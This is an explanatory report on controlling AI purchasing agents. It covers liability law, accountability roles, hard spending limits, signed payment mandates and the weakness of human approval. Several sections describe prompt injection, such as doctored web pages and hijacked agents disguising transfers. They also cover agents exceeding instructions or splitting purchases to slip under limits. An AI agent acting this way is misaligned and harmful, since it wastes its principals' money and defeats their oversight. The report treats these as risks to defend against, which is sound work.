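California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as the bill AB 316, rules out a version of Air Canada's argument. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Other defences remain, so if a parent sues over the weight limit on the car seat page, the retailer can still argue that the page didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the software vendor was partly at fault. The parent also needs a legal ground for the claim, such as California's existing rule that people are responsible for their lack of ordinary care.

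Claiming that an agent's harm was unforeseeable may be a weak defence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Agents have publicly exceeded their instructions often enough that a company knows, or ought to know, that its own might. The paper concludes that a responsible director could not deploy such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. The paper promotes its authors' own system for registering agents, but this argument doesn't depend on the system.

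The EU's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Union, 2024), covers defective products, expressly including software. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but doesn't have to show that anybody was careless. A court will presume the defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required.

The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have excluded products launched that day. Older products stay under the previous rules, though a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Each member state must also pass its own law, and by June 2026 only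 Hungary had done so.

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for professional purposes, or loss of private data. The retailer therefore can't use it to recover $10,000 that a defective agent wasted. The retailer could even be sued itself, because "manufacturer" includes a company that develops a product for its own use or substantially modifies a bought product before putting it into service. It is less clear whether the directive covers a false web page. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that AI software is a product under the directive but information such as media content is not, and a wrong weight limit published by an AI agent involves both software and information.

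In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that might have answered more of these questions. Micallef Grimaud (2026) notes in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that liability therefore rests largely on national law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were split in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

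### What a vendor contract can move

The retailer probably rents its agent from a vendor and would like the vendor to bear the losses. A contract between them can arrange that, but a customer can still claim against the retailer, which must then recover the money under an indemnity, the vendor's promise to reimburse it. Under the EU directive, no contract can limit a liable company's responsibility to the injured person, although a company that has paid can pursue others liable for the same damage. However, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can sign away its right to recover from that firm, so it should look for this clause before agreeing to the contract.

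Limits on the vendor's liability often matter more than the indemnity. Suppose the vendor charges $2,000 a month and caps its liability at a year's fees, or $24,000. A fault that goes unnoticed for a week can waste $70,000, leaving the retailer with a loss of $46,000. The retailer could lose the full $70,000 if the contract excludes payments that the customer "authorised", since the agent paid with the retailer's own credentials. The vendor may also require the customer to review all output before using it. The retailer would breach that term on the first day, because it couldn't review 200 pages a day.

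### Blaming the nearest person

When a company is sued over an agent's decision, it may look for an employee to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude had to do so with unreliable speed readings. Much of the public discussion centred on the pilots' errors.

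The retailer would create a crumple zone if it made one employee approve every item, with 72 seconds for each. If a wrong weight limit got through, the records would show her name, the time and a click on "approve". To find such jobs beforehand, the retailer can ask what the employee would have to do to catch a typical error, and whether she has the time, information and power to do it.

Andreas Matthias made a more radical argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). In his view, a person is responsible for an act only if she controls it, meaning that she knows the relevant facts and can choose to act differently. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control because the machine behaves as its maker specified. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules of behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, and it would be unjust to hold either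 of them responsible. Matthias concluded that society must give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

For a particular failure, Elish's argument would place the blame on somebody higher up who had control, but Matthias's implies that there may be no such person.

Matthias's argument is weak where it infers a lack of control from unpredictable acts. A dog owner doesn't know whom the dog will bite, but she can keep it on a lead. Similarly, the marketing manager can't tell which of 73,000 payments a year will go wrong, but she knows that some will, and the finance director can cap the size of each one. A company can also compensate people without blaming anyone, since it can pay for harm that none of its employees could have prevented.

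So the owner should answer for the mandate and how she supervised it, and the limit setter should answer for the limits. Neither should have to answer for each act. Suppose the agent placed the $50 order because of a doctored web page, the limit held, and the auditor found the order in that week's sample. The marketing manager can then explain what happened, and nobody deserves punishment. That judgment could change if she had already received three warnings about the same trick and not acted on them.

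An owner could write a good mandate and point to it every month while the agent loses money, so she should also answer for the pattern of results, including losses like the one on the lamp. She can become a crumple zone herself if the chief executive insists on 200 pages a day and refuses to pay for anyone to check them. In that case the chief executive should answer for the results, and the owner should have her objection in writing.

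Sometimes no individual is to blame for a harm. A child may be injured, for example, even though the mandate was sound and people heeded the warnings. The company should then compensate the family and change the rule. The family may reasonably feel that this is not enough, but punishing an employee who did her job well would not be a better response.

### The Senior Managers Regime

British banks have followed a similar approach since 2016. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators had found it hard to act against individual executives, partly because committees had made so many of the decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, people in the most senior jobs need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. The bank keeps a map of these responsibilities to make sure a named person is responsible for every area.

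If the bank breaks a rule in the manager's area, the regulator can act against her, but it must show that she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament dropped an earlier plan that would have made her prove she had taken them.

A case at the bank TSB is similar to that of a manager whose agent comes from a vendor. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed its main IT supplier adequately. He was accountable for how far he relied on the supplier, regardless of who wrote the faulty code.

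The retailer has no regulator to approve its managers or fine them, so its board would have to do the asking. Regulators have also brought few cases of this kind, which makes it hard to know how much the regime changes what managers do, as opposed to what they write down. (The US market access rule goes further in one respect and makes a broker's chief executive certify its trading controls every year.)

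The retailer can easily copy the statement and the map by writing half a page for each of the four roles and putting a name beside every row of the decision matrix. For published pages, it should also record who holds editorial responsibility, a term that matters under the EU AI Act. To cover the lamp, the marketing manager's half page should say that she reads the profit on each product every morning and may pause the agent's work on any product without asking anyone.

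## Setting spending limits the agent cannot exceed

The marketing manager has the authority to pause the agent at any time, but the agent can still spend money while she is asleep. If a fault occurs overnight, the amount of money lost before she wakes up depends mainly on the agent's spending limits and whether anything enforces them.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

The easiest way to set a limit is to put a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "Never spend more than $10,000 a day." The agent will probably comply on most days. But an AI model reads that sentence along with supplier emails, web pages and its own earlier notes, and any of these can affect what it does next. After 150 payments, it may have the wrong total for the day. It may also misread an invoice, or act on a statement in a web page that the budget has doubled. If the retailer runs two copies of the agent,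 they can spend $20,000 a day between them while each obeys the instruction.

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for Google's AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the grounds that prompt injection, the hijacking of an agent through text it reads, is infeasible to prevent. The retailer should probably do the same, even if most of its agent's mistakes turn out not to come from attacks.

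A hard limit is one that a system outside the agent enforces and that neither the agent nor its operator can override. A soft limit only produces a warning, which the operator can override. The retailer could use a soft limit to tell the marketing manager when the day's spending reaches $8,000. It shouldn't rely on the warning to stop the spending, because someone who gets the same warning every afternoon will soon dismiss it without reading it.

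### Where to enforce a limit

A card issuer can usually refuse a payment because of its amount, the day's total or the type of merchant. It doesn't know what the goods were for or what the agent has spent on other cards. A bank can refuse transfers to anyone not on an approved list. A wallet, which is software that holds digital money or the keys to it, can run checks before it signs a payment. The retailer's own purchasing system has the most information, including the purpose of an order and the length of a contract, but it can block only the payments that pass through it. An advertising account has its own budgets, and the retailer should find out whether a "daily budget" is a ceiling or an average.

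Limits set in separate places add up. If the agent's card allows $10,000 a day and an advertising account allows another $10,000, the agent can spend $20,000 a day. One system therefore has to track the total. The purchasing system is the natural choice, with card and bank limits as a backstop for payments that bypass it. As a simple but quite good backstop, the retailer can keep the agent's money in a separate account that holds a day or two of spending and has no overdraft or automatic top-up.

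Digital currencies offer similar choices about where to set a limit. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, distinguishes limits in a contract program, in an allowance attached to the currency, and in the wallet. An allowance can cap how much a named spender may transfer, and a programmable wallet can also enforce a cumulative limit.

A check outside the agent can still fail. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a design for agents that pay in digital currency, sets conditions for such a check, most of which also apply to an ordinary purchasing system. The agent must have no other route to the money. The check must read the recipient and the amount from the payment itself, since a hijacked agent could describe a $5,000 transfer as a $50 one. The agent must not be able to change the running totals, or it could reset them. Somebody also has to connect the limit to the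 payments. The broker Knight Capital had failed to connect one of its limits before its trading disaster in 2012.

An agent can also exceed its limit by sending several payments at once. Suppose it has $500 left for the day and sends two $400 payments at the same instant. If the system checks both against the $500 before deducting either, both go through and the agent overspends by $300. Wang's system checks the budget and reserves the money in one step, so the second payment fails.

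Two features of the design could surprise a retailer. It keeps a separate budget for each currency and never converts between them, so an agent with limits of $10,000 and €10,000 can spend both in full. It also allows a payment if any one of the agent's policies permits it, so a forgotten $5,000 policy for emergencies could let the agent exceed its normal $1,000 limit. Wang's targets, which are still to be tested, are to block at least 90 percent of unauthorised payments and to block or escalate at most 5 percent of legitimate ones. Even at 5 percent, the retailer would have up to ten legitimate payments interrupted a day.

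### The kinds of limit

| Limit | The retailer's setting | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per payment | $1,000 | One large mistake | A large purchase in several small payments |
| Per hour | $2,000 in any 60 minutes | A burst of payments | A slow, steady loss |
| Per day | $10,000 from midnight to midnight | A fault that runs all day | A fault that runs all weekend |
| Per supplier | $2,000 in any seven days, unless finance sets another figure | Repeated payments to one supplier | One seller trading under several names |
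| Per purpose | For example, $1,500 a week on photographs | One kind of spending using up the budget | A purchase with the wrong label |
| Expiry date | 90 days after the finance director signs | Authority that everybody has forgotten | Anything before that date |

The retailer holds payments above $1,000 until a person approves them. It chose that figure by comparing the cost of a review with the losses a review might prevent.

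The limit on what the agent can spend money on is the hardest to enforce, because the agent usually labels its own purchases. If it labels a photo shoot "packaging", the cost isn't counted against the photography budget. The retailer can reduce this problem by giving the agent a separate card for each purpose, with each card restricted to the relevant type of merchant.

A supplier limit helps when the agent splits up a purchase. If the agent tries to buy a $4,500 display stand and the payment system rejects the amount, it may instead pay in five instalments of $900, each below $1,000, to finish its task. Two payments at 10:00, two at 11:00 and one at 12:00 also stay within the hourly and daily limits, so the whole purchase goes through in two hours. With the supplier limit, the system refuses the third payment because it would bring the week's total to $2,700.

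By then the supplier has $1,800, which the retailer may have trouble getting back. The purchasing system would do better to compare the value of the whole order, $4,500, with the $1,000 limit before the first payment. The supplier limit is still necessary in case the agent also splits the order. Advertising platforms need their own, higher limits because they may charge thousands of dollars on a normal day.

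### How much an error can cost

Suppose a fault makes the agent waste every dollar it spends, as fast as its limits allow. If somebody notices after *h* hours on the same day, the loss is at most

the smaller of $2,000 × *h* and $10,000.

An error noticed after 3 hours therefore costs at most $6,000, compared with $10,000 without the hourly limit. The $6,000 maximum holds only if the limit applies to any 60-minute period. If the count restarts on the hour, a fault lasting from 10:30 to 13:30 falls into four hours and can cost $8,000. The hourly limit also reduces losses from deliberate attacks. Wang warns that somebody who knows when an agent's permitted hours begin could queue up payments and spend the day's whole budget within seconds. At the retailer, such a burst could take at most $2,000.

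After five hours, the agent has spent the daily budget, and the hourly limit has made no difference to the total. The hourly limit doesn't help over a weekend either. If nobody checks the agent from Friday 18:00 to Monday 06:00, it can spend four daily limits, because the six hours on Friday and the six on Monday are each long enough to spend a full day's limit. The loss can reach $40,000 if the agent spent nothing earlier on Friday. A daily limit that covers any 24 hours would reduce this to $30,000, because the agent could spend the full limit only three times in 60 hours.

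A better limit for the retailer is a $12,000 cap on the agent's total spending that resets only after someone in finance has reviewed and approved the payments, rather than on a schedule.

| When somebody notices | Daily limit only | With the hourly limit | With the sign-off limit too |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 hour | $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| After 3 hours | $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| After 8 hours, same day | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
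| Monday 06:00, after a fault from Friday 18:00 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $12,000 |

At its normal pace of $10,000 a day, the agent will spend the $12,000 it is allowed between sign-offs in less than 29 hours, so if it gets its sign-off on Friday at 18:00, it will stop late on Saturday. The retailer has to pay somebody to review the spending at weekends, let the agent stop, or slow it to $200 an hour so that the money lasts until Monday morning. If whoever signs off resets the limit without looking at the payments, the possible loss goes back up to $40,000.

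### Nested budgets

The retailer's agent may pass work to sub-agents, such as one that buys advertising and one that orders photographs. If each sub-agent gets a copy of the parent's limit, the three agents can together spend $30,000 a day. A nested budget prevents this by also deducting each sub-agent's spending from the parent's budget.

Suppose the parent agent has $10,000 a day, the advertising agent $6,000 and the photography agent $2,000. When the advertising agent pays $500, the payment system subtracts $500 from both that agent's $6,000 and the parent's $10,000. Together, the agents can never spend more than $10,000 a day, even if a fourth is added.

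When a person authorises a sub-agent, Wang's design also reserves the sub-agent's limit from the parent's remaining budget. A sub-agent can do only what its parent may do, and a person, not the parent, must approve the sub-agent's requests. Reserving money can leave some of it idle. If the photography agent spends only $300, the other $1,700 is unavailable for anything else that day. The retailer could instead set limits that add up to more than $10,000 and rely on the parent's cap, but then a runaway advertising agent might use up the budget before anybody has ordered packaging.

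### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

The limits so far depend on the retailer's own systems and those of its bank, card issuer and advertising platforms. When the agent buys from an outside merchant, the merchant and the card company may want proof that it has permission. Google's protocol supplies this through its signed mandates. If the user isn't present for the purchase, it works as follows:

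1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists acceptable items and merchants, while the payment mandate limits things like the amount and the payee.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that runs on ordinary software with no AI model involved, shows both drafts to the user. She confirms her identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. The mandates include the agent's cryptographic key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the matching private key.
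3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed record of its contents and price.
4. The agent prepares "closed" mandates for that exact basket and amount, and signs them with its private key.
5. The agent sends both payment mandates, open and closed, to a credential provider such as a digital wallet company. The provider checks the signatures and limits, then issues a payment token.
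6. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, who checks that the basket meets the user's conditions. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
7. The merchant and the processor issue signed receipts. If there is a dispute, somebody can compare these with the mandates.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in deterministic code, even when a company uses an AI model to communicate with the agent. If a merchant can't tell whether the basket meets a condition, it can ask the user to approve the purchase.

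The protocol has built-in limits on the amount of a payment, the total budget, the payees, the payment dates and how often the agent may reuse a mandate. The budget covers everything the agent spends under a mandate and has no daily reset, so the retailer would need a new mandate every day to enforce a $10,000 daily limit. The protocol has no hourly budget either. The retailer could define one, but any company that didn't recognise the new condition would have to treat it as failed. This default is safe, but it would block a lot of purchases at first.

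A larger weakness is that a hijacked agent might present the same open mandate to several merchants at once. AP2 relies mainly on the deterministic part of the agent's own software to prevent this. Credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The retailer should ask its provider who keeps the running total of spending. The current version also doesn't cover delegation from one agent to another, so a retailer that wants nested budgets has to keep those totals itself.

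The protocol is still changing. Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* describes its first version, which used "Intent" and "Cart" mandates instead of the current ones. Further work on the standard is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards.

### What the card networks offer

Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a token to use in place of a card number, within limits the user has delegated. The network authorises each payment separately, which Zhang and colleagues consider a poor fit for frequent, tiny payments. This is less of a problem for the retailer, because its payments are larger and fewer, and each authorisation gives the card issuer another chance to refuse. Mastercard is also working on Verifiable Intent, which Thoughtworks describes as cryptographic evidence that an agent's action matches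 an authenticated person's instruction.

Visa, Mastercard and Stripe all belong to the foundation behind x402, the protocol that puts a payment inside an ordinary web request. The retailer can infer little from their membership about which limits it could set with each company, so it should test those limits with small payments that ought to fail.

Common standards are some way off. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported in September that the three companies were trying to make their systems work together. EMVCo, the technical body behind payment card specifications, has published a framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments by 30 September (Biometric Update, *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*). The framework may later lead to a specification. *The Alphabet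 Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, since that probably won't happen. For now, the retailer should keep the limits it depends on in its purchasing system and its card and bank settings, and use signed mandates as additional evidence.

### What a valid signature leaves open

When all the signatures are valid, the retailer knows which key holder approved the conditions and that nobody has altered them since. If the checks ran properly, it also knows that the purchase met those conditions, but not whether the purchase was wise. If a mandate allows up to $1,000 of cushion covers, a doctored web page could still lead the agent to order $900 of them when the warehouse already holds 600. Prompt injection can cause poor purchases under AP2, which relies on the user's conditions to limit the damage. Here, a condition about stock levels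 would have helped more than stronger cryptography.

The user's signature may also be weaker evidence of her intent than it seems, because the agent drafts the mandate she signs. If the agent misunderstands the task, its draft may allow ten suppliers when she had two in mind. She can correct this only if she reads the draft carefully.

A valid signature on each purchase also doesn't show that anyone intended the whole series. If the agent places the same $900 order every week for 13 weeks, the retailer spends $11,700 on cushion covers without anyone having decided to spend that much. The weekly supplier limit doesn't prevent this, since $900 is well below it. A limit of $2,000 per quarter on cushion covers would stop the third order.

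Zhang and colleagues call this general problem "misuse under valid authorization". Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports a related concern from the identity company iProov about agents that hold a valid passkey when nobody has verified their specific intent. iProov has a commercial interest in the issue, but the distinction is sound. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that it is no longer enough to check whether a person or account had authorisation, and that somebody must also check whether each economically important step stayed within the mandate.

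### When authority changes after the check

An agent's spending authority can change between the time a system checks it and the time the money leaves. Suppose the agent obtains a token at 9:00 that lets it spend $10,000 over the next 24 hours. At 10:00, the finance director cuts the daily limit to $2,000. If the payment system checks the limit only when it issues a token, the agent can still spend whatever remains of the $10,000.

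The best remedy is to check the current limit at every payment, which needn't cause much delay. Wang aims to add less than 200 milliseconds to a typical payment, or about 40 seconds over the retailer's 200 payments a day. Where a check at every payment isn't possible, tokens should expire quickly. With a 15-minute token, the agent could spend at most one hourly limit of $2,000 before the finance director's change took effect. AP2 also recommends giving an open mandate the shortest life that still lets the agent finish its task.

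Neither remedy can recall a payment already sent. In Wang's design, a person can freeze an agent so that the system signs nothing more for it, but the freeze doesn't cancel payments already released or spending allowances already granted. Somebody has to revoke those allowances where they are held. Thoughtworks stresses that a revocation must spread quickly across agents, wallets and payment providers. For that, the retailer needs a list of every place that holds some of the agent's spending authority, including supplier websites that have saved its card.

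A merchant might also change the basket after the agent has approved it. To guard against this, Google's protocol puts a digital fingerprint of the basket in the closed mandate, and the merchant must compare that fingerprint with the latest version of the basket before completing the sale. The retailer can use a similar check for its suppliers. When the buyer approves a supplier, the purchasing system stores the bank details that finance has verified. Before each payment, the system compares the payment's bank details with the stored ones, and if they differ, it sends the supplier back for approval.

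## Deciding when a person must approve, and making the approval count

The retailer's payment system can hold any payment until a person approves it, but somebody has to read each request, and in the meantime the photographer waits for a deposit or another advertiser takes the slot. An approval threshold is the amount, or level of risk, above which an action must wait for approval. The retailer used a short calculation to set its threshold at $1,000.

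### Working out the threshold

A review saves money only if the action was wrong, the reviewer notices, and the retailer couldn't have recovered the money anyway. The expected saving is *p* × *d* × *s* × *A*, where:

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong
- *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is
- *s* is the share of the amount that the retailer would lose for good
- *A* is the amount

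If *c* is the cost of a review, including the delay, then a review pays when

*p·d·s·A* > *c*, which means when *A* is above *c* / (*p·d·s*).

Suppose three minutes of a reviewer's time costs $2 and the delay costs another $10 on average, so *c* is $12. If 2 percent of payments are wrong, the reviewer catches 60 percent of those, and the retailer never recovers a mistaken payment, the threshold is $12 / (0.02 × 0.6 × 1), or $1,000.

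| Case | *p* | *d* | *s* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | 2% | 0.6 | 1 | $1,000 |
| Payment to a new supplier | 10% | 0.6 | 1 | $200 |
| Supplier that refunds three quarters of a mistaken order | 2% | 0.6 | 0.25 | $4,000 |
| Ordinary payment, inattentive reviewer | 2% | 0.2 | 1 | $3,000 |

Reviewing an average payment of $50 would save 60 cents and cost $12. If the retailer reviewed all 200 payments, it would spend $2,400 a day to save about $120.

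The decision matrix sends even a $50 order from a new supplier to the buyer, which seems to contradict the $200 in the table. But her approval also puts the supplier on the list, and the agent can then pay it up to $2,000 a week. The amount at stake is therefore at least $2,000. (The formula is only about money. Nobody should use it to decide whether the weight limit on a car seat deserves ten minutes of checking.)

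Reviewers also refuse things they should have approved. If a reviewer refuses a sound action with probability *f*, and each such refusal costs *k*, a review pays when

*p·d·s·A* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·k*.

With *f* at 10 percent and *k* at $25, the threshold rises from $1,000 to about $1,200. The cost of a wrong refusal may also grow with the amount, since a larger order usually brings in more profit. If the retailer loses 5 percent of the amount whenever it turns down a good purchase, the threshold is about $1,700. If it loses more than about 12 percent, review is not worth its cost at any amount, because the retailer loses more from refusing good purchases than it saves by stopping bad ones.

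### How many requests one person can review

The agent proposes 400 actions a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take 20 hours. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on requests gets through 120, which leaves 280 in the queue. After five days, 1,400 are waiting.

Queues also form when she has enough time on average, because requests arrive unevenly. She can handle 20 requests an hour. In the simplest textbook model, where arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time from request to decision is 1 / (20 − requests per hour) hours. That is 12 minutes at 15 requests an hour, 30 minutes at 18 and a full hour at 19. Agents tend to send requests in batches, which makes the waits longer. The retailer should therefore plan for about 90 requests per reviewer per day rather than 120.

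A reviewer who rushes through a long queue may catch fewer errors than if she read only part of it carefully. With 400 requests and six hours, she has 54 seconds for each. At an error rate of 2 percent, 8 of the requests are wrong, and if haste cuts her catch rate to 15 percent, she finds 1.2 of them on average. If she instead read 120 random requests properly and caught 60 percent of the errors in them, she would find 1.44 on average, and more if someone had picked out the risky requests for her.

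### How well people review

The catch rate of 0.6 is an assumption, and the evidence suggests that the actual rate is often much lower. The most direct data comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, which by default used to ask users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and later put the figure at 97 percent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high acceptance rates don't prove that users were careless.

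The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. An automated check, itself an AI model, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

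Anthropic published this while making the automated check the default in its own product. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so an employee guarding her company's money may well do better. The decline over a session also comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Still, at a catch rate of 13.6 percent, the retailer's threshold would be about $4,400. At 5 percent it would be $12,000, more than the agent can spend in a day, so no payment would be worth reviewing.

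As users of Claude Code gain experience, they approve fewer steps and instead interrupt when something looks wrong. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study. This way of supervising is reasonable for a programmer who is watching the screen and can restore earlier versions of the files. It works less well for payments, which may go through before anyone interrupts.

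#### Rare errors

Boredom is only part of the problem, because people also miss things that seldom occur. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied tasks like looking for knives in luggage. People missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

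Experts also miss more problems when problems are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancers were common. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in normal work and 12 percent of the same cancers in the later session (*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*).

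The retailer's 2 percent error rate covers many kinds of error, so it may not keep a reviewer alert to each one. Perhaps one payment in a thousand goes to a forged invoice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players in a game about spotting illegal items found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Reading an invoice isn't the same as scanning an image, so these percentages won't carry over exactly, but invoice reviewers probably also miss rare errors more often than common ones.

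#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence independently. Unlike fatigue, it can affect a well-rested reviewer on her first request of the day. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. When a mistake caused a visible failure, participants readily found it. When the code was wrong but passed the available checks, they often missed the defect and were still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. In the researchers' earlier interviews, one person described examining the system's work at first and stopping once it seemed to be doing well.

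Most of the errors that matter to the retailer are silent in this sense. For example, a $900 order for cushion covers looks exactly the same whether or not anyone needs them.

Ben Green reached a broader conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed policies that let governments use algorithms if a person oversees the decisions. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it anyway makes faulty systems look acceptable and shifts blame to the overseer. He proposed that agencies be required to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. The retailer can apply the same test to its own approvals.

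#### Asking to be asked

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6 percent of these seven actions. Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, publishing, deleting and reading private information. Its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

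Most of the damage came from rules that postponed the decision, so the result doesn't necessarily count against the retailer's arrangement, which depends entirely on standing rules. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about one of the seven actions, they approved it two thirds of the time. "Never" rules stopped all 31 of the unwanted actions they covered, and only 15 got through under "allow" rules. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt that they had already done the checking, though the study doesn't establish why they approved so many. Yan also recruited some of the rule writers later, outside the random assignment. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control, so the retailer shouldn't judge its approvals by asking reviewers how in control they feel.

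### Fewer and better requests

The retailer can start by reserving "with approval" for decisions that need human judgment. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks any action a rule forbids, then lets through any action a rule allows, and sends only the rest to a person. Under the retailer's matrix, several people share about 15 approval requests a day.

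It may also help to ask people to approve whole plans, not just single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of requests for single actions but 39 percent of plans. Plans may simply contain more to object to, but people do object to them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers already plan work jointly with their agents, besides restricting them beforehand, watching them and reviewing the results. The retailer's buyer could approve a buying plan on Monday, and the payment system would then let through the orders that match it. The payment system has to enforce the plan, because otherwise the agent could get approval for one plan and follow another.

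An approval request also has to show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports fell into both groups. A purchase request that reads only "Pay invoice 4471" also gives the action without showing its effect.

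*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested how much improving the approval request can help. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 actions, half of them harmful, using one of four versions of the request.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Sound actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
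| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the facts. The last version reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain because the data are compatible with anything from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with either of the last two versions. Half of the actions were harmful, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay suspicious, so the retailer's reviewers will probably miss more.

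The better versions led to more wrong refusals as well, which is a reason to keep *f* in the formula.

### Planted test cases

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, the retailer can plant some to make them more common. Airports already do this with software that projects a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag, notifies the screener when she has found one, and tracks her results.

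Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Ten percent of the 250 real trials contained a T. When the experimenters added 50 trials with feedback, half or all of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the real trials and raised no more false alarms. Later experiments showed that planted targets help only if they closely resemble the real ones, so planting duplicate invoices would do little to help a reviewer notice a doctored supplier website.

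Other results are less encouraging. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared one reader who also saw many planted targets with two independent readers who saw none. Planting raised both the number of targets found and the number of false alarms, and Chen and Howe couldn't recommend a clinical trial. They had hoped to replace the second reader because, in earlier work by Wolfe's group, two people tended to miss the same rare targets. That group had also tried making people search for longer, which didn't solve the problem, so an "Are you sure?" button probably won't help much.

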